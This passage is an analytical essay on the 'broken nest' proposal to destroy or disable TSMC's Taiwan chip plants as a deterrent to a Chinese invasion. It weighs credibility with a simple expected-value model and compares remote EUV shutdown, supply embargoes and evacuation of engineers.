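McKinney and Harris propose destroying TSMC's plants if China invades, a punishment that doesn't depend on American forces. They call the strategy "broken nest," after a Chinese proverb that asks how any eggs could stay whole under a broken nest. TSMC is China's most important chip supplier. China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, and the only other company that could make cutting-edge designs, Samsung, is based in South Korea, an American ally. Without TSMC's plants, they argue, China's high-tech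 industries would stall during a huge war effort, and the economic damage would last for years after the fighting. The Communist Party bases its claim to rule on growth and order at home, so a long slump could endanger its leaders.

In the model's terms, this argument is mostly about L, the chips China would lose, and export controls have weakened it since 2021. McKinney adds that if China's own chipmakers fail to catch up, seizing Taiwan's industry could look like the only way to get ahead in computing. In that case G, the value of the captured factories, rises as L falls, and the main reason for destroying the plants would be to keep them out of China's hands.

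In their 2021 paper, McKinney and Harris combine the threat to destroy Taiwan's chip plants with other measures, and they say that none of the punishments would be enough to deter China alone. They also want Taiwan to buy sea mines and mobile missiles, prepare for guerrilla resistance and threaten chip plants on the mainland. The United States would plan sanctions and might signal that Japan, South Korea and Australia could build nuclear weapons if Taiwan fell. The threat to TSMC is the centrepiece of the proposal, but critics who ask only whether the loss of TSMC would stop an invasion are testing a weaker version of it.

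Chinese leaders would have to be sure that Taiwan would carry out the threat. McKinney and Harris suggest an automatic mechanism, triggered once Taiwan confirmed an invasion. They also suggest that Taiwan's leaders declare publicly that they would never let an enemy have the industry. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that public threats are easier to believe because leaders who back down from them suffer politically at home.

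America and its allies would announce in advance that they would take in Taiwan's chip workers, and would plan a quick evacuation with Taipei. In an interview about McKinney and Harris's paper, McKinney said that a country can rebuild machinery in time, but needs skilled people to do it. An evacuation would deny those people to China and let the industry revive somewhere else. It would also reduce the harm that destroying the factories would do to Taiwan's friends, which would make the threat more believable. But Taiwan would need these workers if it held out, and a government that flew them to safety first might have trouble persuading everyone else to stay and fight.

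### Why the threat came with reassurance

McKinney and Harris also want to make peace more bearable for Beijing. They use the term "cost of restraint" for what China gives up by not attacking. They think this cost is rising because people in Taiwan identify less and less with the mainland, and because the Chinese Nationalist Party (KMT), which favours closer ties, has declined. In the model, a rising cost of restraint lowers S, the value of leaving things as they are.

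Under McKinney and Harris's proposal, Washington would say plainly that Taiwan's status is undetermined and that it has no plans to support independence, while still opposing any use of force. They recall that Mao Zedong told Henry Kissinger in 1975 that Taiwan might return in a hundred years, and that he would not want it yet because it was full of counter-revolutionaries. They hope to make the island "unwantable" again for a while. In an interview, McKinney spoke of keeping the peace for roughly the next decade without settling the dispute. McKinney and Harris also warn against withdrawing American forces from the region before the punishments are credible, since China might see an opportunity to attack.

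Eric Chan, of the US Air Force, replied in the same journal. Roger Cliff (2022) describes Chan's case and adds his own in *Broken Nest*, an Army War College podcast about the dispute. Chan objects that the United States already offers Beijing these reassurances. He also denies that Taiwan is drifting away, because polls there have repeatedly found that the vast majority want to keep the island's present ambiguous status. Cliff agrees that the reassurances are existing policy and so would not make restraint any easier for China.

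The polls are weaker evidence than Chan suggests. McKinney and Harris are writing about identity, and a person can stop feeling Chinese and still prefer not to provoke a war by declaring independence. Beijing may also fear a status quo that most Taiwanese would happily keep forever. The objection that America already offers the reassurances is stronger. It means the proposal adds little except the punishment, unless Washington could make Beijing believe promises that it now doubts.

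### The American versions

Robert O'Brien, the former national security adviser, told a conference in November 2022 that if China took the factories intact, "which I don't think we would ever allow", it would have a monopoly over chips like OPEC's over oil, according to Army Technology's *US Won’t Let China Take Taiwan Chip Makers*. The following March he said that America and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands". When the interviewer asked whether the plants would really be gone, he replied, "I can't imagine they'd be intact." Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023) notes that he did not explicitly say a plan existed. He has since backed away, clarifying three times that only the Chinese Communist Party would really destroy TSMC, according to *戰時會摧毀台積電的是美國？還是中共？* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site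 蕃新聞.

Seth Moulton, a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts, raised the idea only as an example, though he is often listed as a supporter. At a Milken Institute conference in May 2023, the host asked him how American chip policy could deter China. Moulton answered that one idea in circulation was to tell the Chinese that "if you invade Taiwan, we're gonna blow up TSMC". Taipei Times (2023), citing the full video, reports that he said this was not necessarily the best strategy and that the Taiwanese disliked it. Another panellist, the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy, called it a terrible idea because of the damage it would do to the world economy. Moulton then said twice that he was not promoting it, but that American policymakers were actively debating such things.

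Elbridge Colby has been the most insistent advocate of destroying the factories if China invades. In May 2023 he wrote on Twitter that it would be "insane to let TSMC fall into China's hands untouched". He also rejected the view that the choice belonged to Taipei: "Sorry but that's not just a Taiwanese decision." In February 2024 he wrote that "disabling or destroying TSMC is table stakes" if China is taking over Taiwan, and that the Taiwanese should realise this would be the least of their problems. Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan* reproduces the post. The Asia Business Daily's *'TSMC Chotohwa Strategy' Growing Geopolitical Risks Amid US-China Conflict* reports his warning that if Taiwan is unwilling to destroy TSMC, it will look irresolute and make an invasion more likely.

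Colby's views have mattered more since he became the Pentagon's under secretary for policy in 2025. At his confirmation hearing that March, he stressed ordinary military defence. Taipei Times (2025) reports that he called Taiwan's fall a potential "disaster for American interests" and urged Taiwan to concentrate on "denying an invasion and riding out a blockade" and to spend nearer 10% of its GDP on defence. Senator Tom Cotton asked why he seemed to have softened on defending the island. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-298*, Colby answered that the military balance had deteriorated dramatically and he wanted to avoid a futile effort that would destroy the American military.

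An interim strategy memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in 2025 also made deterring an invasion of Taiwan the armed forces' main concern, under the label "denial defense". Colby was still at the Pentagon in August 2026, when Chavez (2026) reported on his visit to Southeast Asia in *Colby pushes back on dwindling stockpile reports amid Southeast Asia tour*. There is no public sign that he has turned his posts about TSMC into policy or withdrawn them.

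Tom's Hardware treats Colby's position as a form of the broken nest, and implies that the 2021 paper attributes China's interest in Taiwan to the island's chips. The paper instead attributes China's growing assertiveness to the military balance and to politics in Taiwan. It also says that the strategy depends on the United States doing nothing that Chinese leaders would regard as an act of war. If the United States bombed Taiwan during a Chinese invasion, it would almost certainly violate that condition. McKinney has since stressed that Washington was meant to support Taiwan's leaders and never to act on its own. But the paper contributed to the confusion by calling on "the United States and Taiwan" to lay the plans together.

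O'Brien and Colby also have a different main aim, which is to keep China from getting the plants if it defeats Taiwan. McKinney and Harris want the threat to prevent an invasion, so for them it has failed if Taiwan ever has to carry it out.

### When the threat would change China's decision

The model from the first section shows what the supporters and critics disagree about. Take some invented numbers. China has a 60% chance of winning (p = 0.6). Taiwan's political value V is 100, the captured factories G are worth 20, the general harm of war C is 50, the lost chips L come to 10, and leaving things as they are, S, is worth 5. With no threat to the factories, an attack is worth

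0.6 × (100 + 20) − 50 − 10 = 12

That is more than 5, so China attacks.

Now Taiwan threatens to destroy the plants if China invades. Destruction would wipe out G. It would also add 8 to L, because some plants might otherwise have survived and supplied China again. If Beijing puts the chance of destruction at q, an attack is worth

0.6 × (100 + 20 × (1 − q)) − 50 − (10 + 8q) = 12 − 20q

China holds back when this is less than 5, which happens when q is above 35%. So Beijing could think that Taiwan was probably bluffing and still decide not to invade.

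But if Taiwan's political value is 150, an attack is worth 42 − 20q. Even if destruction were certain, China would get 22 from attacking and 5 from waiting, so no threat to the factories could deter it.

Other changes matter nearly as much:

| Change to the example | Value of attacking | Chance of destruction needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 − 20q | Above 35% |
| Taiwan's political value rises from 100 to 150 | 42 − 20q | No chance is high enough |
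| China's chance of winning rises from 60% to 70% | 24 − 22q | Above 86% |
| The value of peace falls from 5 to −5 | 12 − 20q | Above 85% |
| The value of peace rises from 5 to 10 | 12 − 20q | Above 10% |
| China halves its dependence, so L is 5 and destruction adds 4 | 17 − 16q | Above 75% |
| The other costs of war rise from 50 to 60 | 2 − 20q | None: China is already deterred |

The rows on the value of peace show why McKinney and Harris cared so much about reassurance. Even a fairly credible threat fails if Beijing comes to dread the status quo, but a much less credible one is enough when Beijing is nearly content.

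David Sacks, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, puts China in the row with the high political value. He thinks a government that chose to invade would already have accepted the economic consequences. McKinney and Harris think Chinese leaders weigh Taiwan against other goals, such as the party's targets of "socialist modernization" by 2035 and a "great modern socialist country" by 2049, and that an invasion followed by a long economic crisis would put both targets out of reach. The two sides could agree on the arithmetic and still reach opposite conclusions because they assume different values of V.

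Chan's main criticism is that any war across the strait would do China so much economic damage that the loss of the chip industry would be minor by comparison. Cliff mostly agrees, and points out that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year. A war would probably end that trade whatever happened to TSMC.

As with the silicon shield, though, even a small addition to China's expected losses can change a close decision. In the example, the threat adds at most 20 to other losses of 50, and that is enough to deter the invasion. If the other losses are as overwhelming as Chan says, the better conclusion is that China is probably deterred already and that Taiwan has little reason to threaten its own industry.

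Cliff's deeper objection is that nobody outside Beijing can make this calculation. A government is a group, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a group's choices need not be consistent in the way a rational person's are. China's leaders also care about staying in power. Their legitimacy rests on rising living standards and on recovering lost territory, above all Taiwan, so they might accept almost any harm to avoid losing the island for good. Cliff also does not think they want Taiwan for material reasons. Trade and travel across the strait were nearly unrestricted when he spoke, so China already had most of the practical benefits of unification, and the rest was symbolic.

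That is a good reason to distrust precise numbers, including the ones above. But it doesn't favour Sacks over McKinney and Harris, because if outsiders can't measure V, they can't know that it is too large for the threat to work. Cliff concludes that the proposal has some merit, since anything that makes an attack worse for China can only help to deter it. He mainly objects to relying on punishment. He doubts that China could yet conquer Taiwan, partly on the basis of an analysis published in 2015, and wants the United States to focus on being able to defeat an invasion. Chan would go further and threaten to destroy China's military, which Cliff rejects as a step towards the all-out war that everyone is trying to avoid.

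Beijing may also expect to lose the plants even without a threat. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, told CBS that a war would destroy the company along with everything else, according to 蕃新聞. If Chinese leaders believe this, they already assign a high q, and a formal threat can only raise it the rest of the way to certainty. The threat is most useful against a leader who expects a quick victory with little damage, which is the kind of war McKinney and Harris fear China is planning.

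### Why Taiwan might not go through with it

McKinney says that the idea came partly from a Chinese science fiction series, *The Three-Body Problem*, in which Earth holds off an alien invasion by threatening to send a signal that would expose both worlds to destruction. The series also illustrates the standard objection, because in its last book the aliens attack as soon as control of the signal passes to someone they correctly expect not to send it.

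Taiwan's leaders would face a similar choice once Chinese troops were landing. If Taiwan might still win, they would want the industry to help pay for rebuilding. If it was losing, its people would need the factories for their livelihood under Chinese rule, and its leaders could perhaps use them to bargain. Waiting to destroy the factories would look sensible on almost any day of the war, until the government had waited so long that it lost control of them.

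China can encourage hesitation about destroying the plants. 蕃新聞 describes an August 2026 article by 湖畔看局 ("Lakeside View"), a Beijing social media account about Taiwan. The article says China should offer TSMC and the Taiwanese public guarantees for the period after unification. TSMC would keep its managerial independence and gain access to the mainland's vast market, and smaller firms and ordinary households would share in the benefits. Anyone who half believed this would find it harder to destroy the plants. The article suggests that some people in Beijing want Taiwanese people to believe TSMC would survive a takeover, though it is not an official offer.

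Making the threat publicly adds less credibility than it would in an ordinary crisis. Fearon's argument depends on voters being able to punish a leader for backing down, but a president whose country is being conquered may never face another election. Voters also might not want to punish the leader, since many of them would have wanted the factories to stay open.

American leaders would have different reasons to hesitate. They don't live in Taiwan and would care less than Taiwan's leaders about its economy after a Chinese victory, so they would find it easier to order the destruction itself. But Chinese troops might be inside the plants by then, and an attack could start a great-power war, which would especially deter American leaders if they had stayed out of the fighting to avoid one. The threat is more believable if the United States is already at war with China, but then carrying it out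 would add little to the harm China was already suffering.

Suppose Beijing sees a 40% chance that Taiwan's leaders would give the order and a 70% chance that their people would carry it out in time. Then q is 28%, which is below the 35% needed in the example. If there is also a 30% chance that the United States would destroy the plants when Taiwan failed to, q rises to about 50%. This is the best argument for Colby's claim that the decision isn't Taiwan's alone, because a second government that might act can make up for Beijing's doubts about the first. But it means telling Taiwan that its ally might bomb it against its will.

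### What an automatic trigger would add

An automatic trigger is meant to overcome this hesitation. If it raised the chance of an order from 40% to 90%, and the chance of success stayed at 70%, q would be 63%.

An automatic trigger for destroying the factories would deter China only if Beijing knew about it. If Beijing suspected that Taiwan could switch it off, the trigger would deter little more than an ordinary promise to destroy them. Yet any elected government would want an off switch in case of a mistake. Giving Taiwan's leaders more power to stop the destruction would make the system safer in peacetime, but it would also give China more reason to expect them to use that power in a war.

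The designers of the threat would also have to define what counts as an invasion. China could blockade Taiwan, seize a small outlying island or bombard military bases without landing on the main island. If the threat didn't cover these steps, it wouldn't deter China from taking them, but if it did, Taiwan would have to destroy its main industry over a crisis that might have passed.

The timing of the destruction matters even in a full invasion. The example assumed that Taiwan would destroy the plants at the start, regardless of who later won. If Taiwan waited until it was clearly losing, China would risk the extra loss of chips only in the wars it won, and q would have to exceed 42% for the threat to deter it. Early destruction therefore deters more. But China loses 40% of the time in the example, and in those wars Taiwan would have destroyed its own factories even though it repelled the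 invasion.

A system that automatically destroys the factories when it detects an invasion could also be set off by a military exercise. The Taipei Times has reported large Chinese drills around the island that simulate an attack from several directions. A false alarm could do more damage than many wars. It would also remove one of China's reasons not to invade, since China would have no Taiwanese chips left to lose.

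How much this should count against a trigger depends on how likely a mistake is, which nobody knows. Suppose the chance is 0.5% a year, or about 5% over the decade McKinney has in mind, and the trigger cuts the chance of an invasion in that decade from 10% to 7%. Taiwan would be accepting five percentage points of risk to its factories in return for three points less risk of war. It might still be right to make that trade, because in a war it would probably lose the factories and a great many lives. TSMC's foreign customers could reasonably reject the trade, because if a war would stop their chips anyway, the trigger would raise their total chance of losing them from 10% to about 12%.

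McKinney now prefers disabling the machines remotely, partly because this would avoid accidental triggering. The 2021 paper does not discuss the danger of accidents.

### Self-harm as a signal

Some critics argue that the threat would mostly hurt the country making it. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles, so destroying TSMC would weaken the island's defence during a war, and suggests an embargo on chip sales to China instead. This objection is not very persuasive for a short war, which Taiwan would fight mainly with weapons it had already built, but it could matter more in a long one.

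McKinney and Harris replied to their critics that refusing even to consider such self-harm would show the world "a dangerous unwillingness to take risks in pursuit of self-defense". Colby makes the same argument about resolve. The National Interest replies that a signal doesn't become effective just because it requires sacrifice. Taiwan can also show that it would fight by raising defence spending, lengthening military service and building larger stocks of munitions. These measures also require sacrifice, and they make an invasion harder.

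Another objection is that destroying the plants would make the worst outcome permanent, for Taiwan and for everyone who buys its chips. McKinney replies that this is the purpose, because a deterrent is weaker if China can hope to undo the damage. He thinks Flournoy's warning about the cost to the world economy oddly implies that America would want to keep buying advanced chips from Taiwan after a Chinese conquest. His reply is fair to critics who assume that trade would continue, but less fair to those who hope that Taiwan might be liberated, or remain partly independent after a ceasefire, and would then need its industry back.

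### Reactions in Taiwan and China

Taiwan's government has rejected the idea whenever it has come up. After Moulton's remarks spread in May 2023, the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that the armed forces had a duty to protect Taiwan's people and strategic resources and would not tolerate anyone bombing its facilities, according to Taiwan News. McKinney treats this as a response to a distorted story about an American plot. He is partly right, since Chiu was talking about outsiders, but Taiwanese officials have not welcomed the original proposal either, under which Taiwan itself would make the threat. Chen Ming-tong, then head of the National Security Bureau, said in October 2022 that even if China got the golden hen, it would not be able to make it lay golden eggs. McKinney complains that such statements almost invite China to take TSMC. The rejection is a serious problem for the threat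 McKinney and Harris designed, because only Taiwan's government could make it and that government says there is no need.

Colby's posts caused alarm and anger in Taiwan. Brian Hioe (2025), a commentator for the Taiwanese magazine *New Bloom*, says that an American attack on TSMC would be an act of war. He also says the posts fed what Taiwanese call "US-skeptic" discourse, the argument that Washington can't be trusted to defend the island. Hioe's *Bad Taiwan Takes* notes that Colby had promoted the idea by sharing a post from a pro-Beijing influencer.

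Beijing made use of the material. Chinese state media began discussing an American "plan for the destruction of Taiwan" in February 2023, and the foreign minister, Qin Gang, repeated the phrase the next month. When Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, gave O'Brien an award, a Chinese spokesperson accused her party of selling Taiwan away. In May a Chinese television programme posted part of Moulton's answer on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The clip kept his remark that the idea was not necessarily the best strategy but left out his statement that he wasn't promoting it. Taiwan's premier said the remarks had been taken out of context, possibly as part of a Chinese "cognitive warfare" campaign, according to FTV News' *Congressman's 'bomb TSMC' remarks taken out of context* (2023).

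McKinney argues that the campaign almost always left out the condition that China would have to invade first, and that its purpose was to make rational debate impossible. Both points seem right, but they don't answer Sacks's objection that talk of destroying the plants is "a gift" to Chinese propagandists. A policy that is easy to misrepresent does harm even when the misrepresentation is unfair, and propagandists had little need to edit Colby's posts, in which he said openly that Taiwan would not have the final word.

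Talk of destroying the plants could also drive away investors and customers. Taiwanese legislators questioned ministers about Moulton in the same week that the investor Warren Buffett said he disliked TSMC's location, having sold most of a $4 billion stake within months of buying it, according to The Washington Times (2023). Buffett was worried about war in general, but an official plan to destroy the plants would give investors and customers another reason to leave. If customers left, the United States would have less at stake in Taiwan.

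Sacks's warning about Taiwan's will to resist is more serious. If weaker resistance raises China's chance of winning from 60% to 70% in the example, Beijing must think destruction 86% likely, rather than 35%, to be deterred. Above 73%, even certain destruction would not deter it. This effect is also why Cliff is wrong to say that extra costs can only help.

But Sacks offers no evidence about how large the effect would be. The polls Chan cites are about independence and unification, and no well-known survey has asked Taiwanese people whether they would fight less hard if their government planned to destroy the plants. McKinney and Harris cite research showing that people in Taiwan differ widely in their support for fighting even a war of self-defence, and they admit that scorched earth and guerrilla warfare would be unappealing. Morale may well depend on who makes the threat, because voters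 might see a plan debated and adopted by Taiwan's parliament as defiance, while the same plan announced from Washington would look like abandonment.

Taipei could try to avoid the public argument by warning Beijing in private. That would spare Taiwanese voters and foreign investors, but it would give up the public commitment that was supposed to make the threat believable. Beijing could also publish the warning whenever it wanted to embarrass Taiwan's government, for instance in the weeks before an election.

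## Disabling the factories without bombing them

Taiwan's security chief saw no need to destroy TSMC, because he thought an invader could not run its plants. If he was right, nobody has to threaten Taiwan's main industry, or bomb a partner's property, to keep China from getting leading-edge chips. Foreign suppliers could stop serving the plants, and ASML, the Dutch maker of EUV machines, can reportedly switch its machines off remotely.

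### What a captured fab would need from abroad

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, made this argument in a CNN interview in the summer of 2022. He said the fabs need constant contact with outside suppliers for everything from spare parts and chemicals to software diagnosis, according to van Gerven's *TSMC chairman*. An army that took them by force could not operate them. The Taipei Times reported that Liu added that China, which provided about 10% of TSMC's business, would suddenly lose its most advanced components, so "people will think twice on this". In the model's terms, he was claiming that G (the value of captured factories) is low and L (the chips China would lose) is high.

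That October the security chief, Chen Ming-tong, told legislators that TSMC would more or less have to close without ASML and its other foreign suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Will Defend TSMC From US Bombing*. Neither man was a neutral judge, since Liu ran a company that American writers had proposed to destroy and Chen was answering questions about that proposal. But good independent evidence also shows that the plants depend on foreigners.

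The EUV machines are the clearest case. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that costs about $180 million and has over 100,000 components from about 5,000 suppliers. It needs constant adjustment, spare parts and software updates. ASML keeps roughly 10,000 support engineers in its customers' fabs around the world, working day and night in twelve-hour shifts. Each trains for nearly a year before working on a machine alone, and much of what they know is not written down, such as how to detect a coming breakdown by touch, as one engineer reportedly did.

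A working EUV machine can't make a chip by itself. A few companies, most of them Japanese, supply the light-sensitive chemicals that hold the pattern, and Tokyo Electron makes essentially all the equipment that applies and develops them. Two or three firms worldwide make the blank plates for the master patterns. Suppliers spend years tuning these products to the machine and to one another, so a fab can't switch to a substitute without long testing.

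TSMC also needs its customers' designs. Nvidia and Apple would presumably stop sending theirs to an occupied plant, but this would hinder an occupier less than losing the machines. China has capable chip designers of its own, such as Huawei, though they rely heavily on American software.

### How long the plants could keep running

Yadav and Reason write in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre that the most advanced machines might not work properly for even a day without skilled staff. The more important question is how long the machines would keep working if the staff stayed but the foreign suppliers left. Nobody has ever cut off a leading-edge fab, so the best evidence comes from a dispute over fabs in mainland China.

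American toolmakers are not allowed to service China's most advanced fabs, but Dutch and Japanese companies still do. In April 2026 members of both houses of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop them. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts expect the machines to be inoperable within a year of losing service. It also gives reasons to doubt this. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire Chinese engineers for this work, and those engineers would still be in China, earning more, after their employers left. Unauthorised vendors already sell parts, and Chinese equipment for etching and for depositing thin layers is at or near the standard that advanced chips require. But if ASML's lithography machines in China failed, advanced chipmaking there might stop for some years.

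A captured TSMC fab would probably be harder to keep running than a fab in China. Its newest lines use EUV machines, which no Chinese fab is known to have run in production, and its engineers might refuse to cooperate. But TSMC's staff know these machines better than almost anyone, and some might work for an occupier. A year is therefore a reasonable guess, though only a guess, for how long the leading-edge lines would keep running. Older lines that don't need EUV could last longer. Their chips would be of little use for advanced AI, but China could still use them in cars and weapons.

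### The case for withholding supplies

Because of this dependence, David Sacks, in the Council on Foreign Relations article, prefers an American ban on supporting captured plants to bombing them. A ban would achieve what O'Brien and Colby want without an American attack on Taiwan, and it would give Chinese propagandists less material.

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the companies that Sacks names, are already barred from servicing China's advanced fabs, yet those fabs still make advanced chips. The fabs had time to prepare and can buy Chinese substitutes for some American tools, so this is an imperfect test, but it suggests that an American ban would not be enough unless the Netherlands and Japan joined it.

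Those governments have been reluctant in peacetime. Servicing machines in China brings in as much as a quarter of some companies' income, according to ChinaTalk. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that countries should be responsible for their own export controls, in letters linked in a reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article. TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cites an August 2026 report by the Dutch outlet NU.nl that Washington was preparing to press for a near-total ban on ASML's sales to China. An invasion would make both governments much more willing to act, but keeping the ban in place for years would be harder than getting them to impose it.

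Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, explain why an embargo on the factories might not last. They imagine that China surrounds Taiwan with military exercises in 2027 until TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion, then offers to buy 51% of the company in return for safe passage for ships and aircraft. In this scenario, no soldier has entered a fab and the staff are still at work. Washington could ban new tools for the plants, but Beijing, as majority owner, could decide who got the world's best chips. It could keep selling to American companies, which would lobby for an accommodation, and reward allied countries whose suppliers stayed. Collins and Erickson note that American policymakers avoided serious sanctions on Russian oil for more than a year after Russia invaded Ukraine because they feared the cost at home. They consider TSMC several times more important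 to the world economy than Russia's oil sector.

They acknowledge that the scenario is unlikely. Trade with the occupier would be much harder to defend politically after a bloody invasion, but the same temptation would exist. Every month without chips would hurt the countries enforcing the ban, and each would have an incentive to let its own suppliers return first. Yadav and Reason also expect governments to impose sanctions after an invasion but doubt that they could sustain them.

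McKinney separately objects that statements like Chen's almost invite China to take TSMC. Whether Beijing would see them that way depends on whether it believes Chen. If Chinese leaders think the fabs would be useless to them, they gain nothing by capturing the fabs undamaged. But if they think Chinese engineers could get the fabs working, they would learn from such statements that nobody plans to stop them from trying.

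### Could Chinese engineers make the plants work?

McKinney is confident in Chinese engineers because of what they achieved with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, the generation before EUV. China's largest foundry, SMIC, surprised many observers by using DUV machines to make 7-nanometre chips, which it did by printing several patterns on the same wafer. Gilli and colleagues note, however, that this method is expensive, produces more faulty chips and becomes less competitive at 5 nanometres and below.

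This supports McKinney less than it appears to. China made those chips with ASML machines it had stockpiled before export restrictions took effect, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, and ASML may still service such machines. SMIC has shown that Chinese engineers can do more with foreign equipment than its makers intended, but not that they can manage without the makers' help, as an occupier of TSMC would have to.

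China's efforts to build its own machines are a better test. In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started mass-producing advanced DUV machines and was due to deliver the first that year to SMIC and two other Chinese chipmakers. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day. A month before the report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected China to reach commercial scale only in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026).

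Investors may have overreacted. Gilli and colleagues count only five machines due for delivery in 2026 and regard them as still in development. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares those five with ASML's 130 a year. Five machines don't refute a forecast about commercial scale, but they make it look cautious. In November the Shanghai toolmaker SMEE said that more than 90% of the key components in its chipmaking lithography systems were Chinese and that the machines were moving into volume production (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). The 2025 CSIS article advises caution about such announcements because Chinese firms and local governments win funding and recognition by exaggerating, and because earlier rumours of a 5-nanometre breakthrough proved false.

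China is further behind in EUV. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype early that year. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) reports that former ASML engineers, some working under fake names, built it by copying older machines. According to StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*, the prototype generated extreme ultraviolet light but had made no working chips, and precision optics were a major obstacle. The official target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. In August 2026 James still described it as a prototype that had made no chips.

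China may also have obtained a real EUV machine. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's executives in 2026 that the US government believed one could be operating in China, according to DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026). ASML denied this and said it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any part specially designed for one. The US government has published no evidence.

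Even if the accusation is true, Gilli and colleagues doubt that one machine would help China much. Engineers can take it apart and learn how a component works, but that won't teach them how to make thousands of components work together without interfering with one another. ASML and its suppliers learned this over decades of trial and error. Then China would have to develop matching chemicals, plates and inspection tools.

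China's slow progress supports Sacks's argument for the next few years, because China can't yet make the parts that wear out in an EUV machine or replace the machine when it fails. It doesn't prove that the plants would stay idle, since keeping captured machines running is easier than building new ones. McKinney's warning applies more to the 2030s. If the Shenzhen project succeeds, an occupier might hope to restart TSMC's best lines with Chinese help, and a threat to withhold ASML's support would be a much weaker deterrent.

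Sacks also overlooks what China could learn from idle plants. Its engineers could study many EUV machines and would have access to TSMC's records and perhaps some of its staff. Gilli and colleagues accept that access to a machine could speed up work on individual parts and reveal some design choices. Withholding supplies or switching the machines off would not prevent this, but destroying them would prevent most of it.

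### The reported remote shutdown

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. American officials had privately raised the danger with Dutch and Taiwanese officials, and ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could shut the machines down remotely. The report, which the South China Morning Post republished in full as *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*, relies on anonymous sources. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, and the American agencies Bloomberg contacted did not respond.

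McKinney says that Taiwan's technology minister, who had just taken office, implied that the shutdown could be used on Taiwan's machines. Neither ASML nor TSMC is known to have confirmed this on the record since. Both have commercial reasons for silence. A customer might hesitate to spend $180 million on a machine that ASML could turn off, and TSMC's customers might worry about a mistaken shutdown.

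McKinney concludes that Taiwan and its Dutch supplier appear to have adopted a modified version of the broken nest and to be "actively messaging" it. That is a lot to infer from an anonymous report. He also writes that the Dutch government has practised using the switch, but the published text says only that the government simulated an invasion to assess the risks.

His reasons for preferring a shutdown to explosives are more persuasive. A shutdown could stop all the EUV machines at nearly the same moment. He overstates its safety, because someone could still trigger it by mistake, but Taiwan could recover from that much more easily than from a mistaken demolition.

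McKinney also thinks involving ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more credible. Dutch ministers would not be destroying their own country's main industry, and Chinese troops could not reach them. They might still hesitate, because TSMC is ASML's biggest customer for EUV machines, China could retaliate against Dutch trade, and no treaty obliges the Netherlands to help defend Taiwan. Even so, a Dutch minister would have less to lose by giving the order than a Taiwanese president who still hoped to win.

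Secrecy is a bigger problem. A capability can't deter Beijing if Beijing doubts it, and a leak followed by years of silence is only a hint. A detailed public demonstration would be more convincing but would also help China prepare. The Dutch government could avoid that dilemma by promising to use every means it has to stop captured machines, without describing any of them, but it has made no such public promise.

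### Moving the engineers out

Plants also stop if the people who run them leave. McKinney and Harris included evacuation in their "broken nest" strategy, and Yadav and Reason treat it as a separate strategy. Organisers would have to identify the irreplaceable staff in advance, and Yadav and Reason consider such an evacuation unlikely.

Collins and Erickson note that Chinese forces around the island could block an evacuation of chip engineers, so it would have to begin before the fighting. If Taiwan flew them out during a crisis that then passed, it would have frightened the public and halted its own plants for nothing. Many engineers would also refuse to leave without their families.

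Workers who stayed might still keep China from using the plants. Collins and Erickson argue that an occupier can stop people from doing things far more easily than it can force them to do difficult work well. A leading-edge fab needs thousands of careful decisions a day, so its output would collapse if staff stopped making an effort. TSMC could strengthen their resolve with share grants that become void if China takes control. It is hard to know how long such resistance would last under occupation, when workers would have families to feed and the authorities could punish them. The threat to withhold effort is least believable over the long run, when China would most want the workers' help.

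### Comparing the options

| Measure | Speed | Reversibility | Who decides | Credibility | Harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote shutdown | Immediate, but reportedly only for EUV machines | High at first, if ASML cooperates | ASML and TSMC, probably with the Dutch government | Fairly high if the capability exists; nobody has confirmed it publicly | No direct injuries; lost jobs and a worldwide chip shortage |
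| Withheld supplies | Gradual; perhaps up to a year for the most advanced lines | High at first, lower as machines wear out | The US, Dutch, Japanese and other governments | High after an invasion, doubtful over many years | Much the same as a shutdown, but slower |
| Evacuation of engineers | Depends on warning; very difficult once fighting starts | Partial, because some people may not return | Taiwan, the host countries and the engineers | Low without an agreed plan | Dangerous journeys, separated families, lower morale |
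| Physical destruction | Immediate | Very low; rebuilding would take years | Taiwan, or the United States acting alone | Doubtful, for the reasons in the previous section | Possible deaths in and around the plants, plus the same economic losses |

Governments could combine a shutdown with a supply ban. The shutdown would stop the newest lines at once, and the ban would then make them harder to restart and gradually affect the older lines. Neither measure requires Taiwan to announce that it will destroy anything.

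### What reversibility gives and takes away

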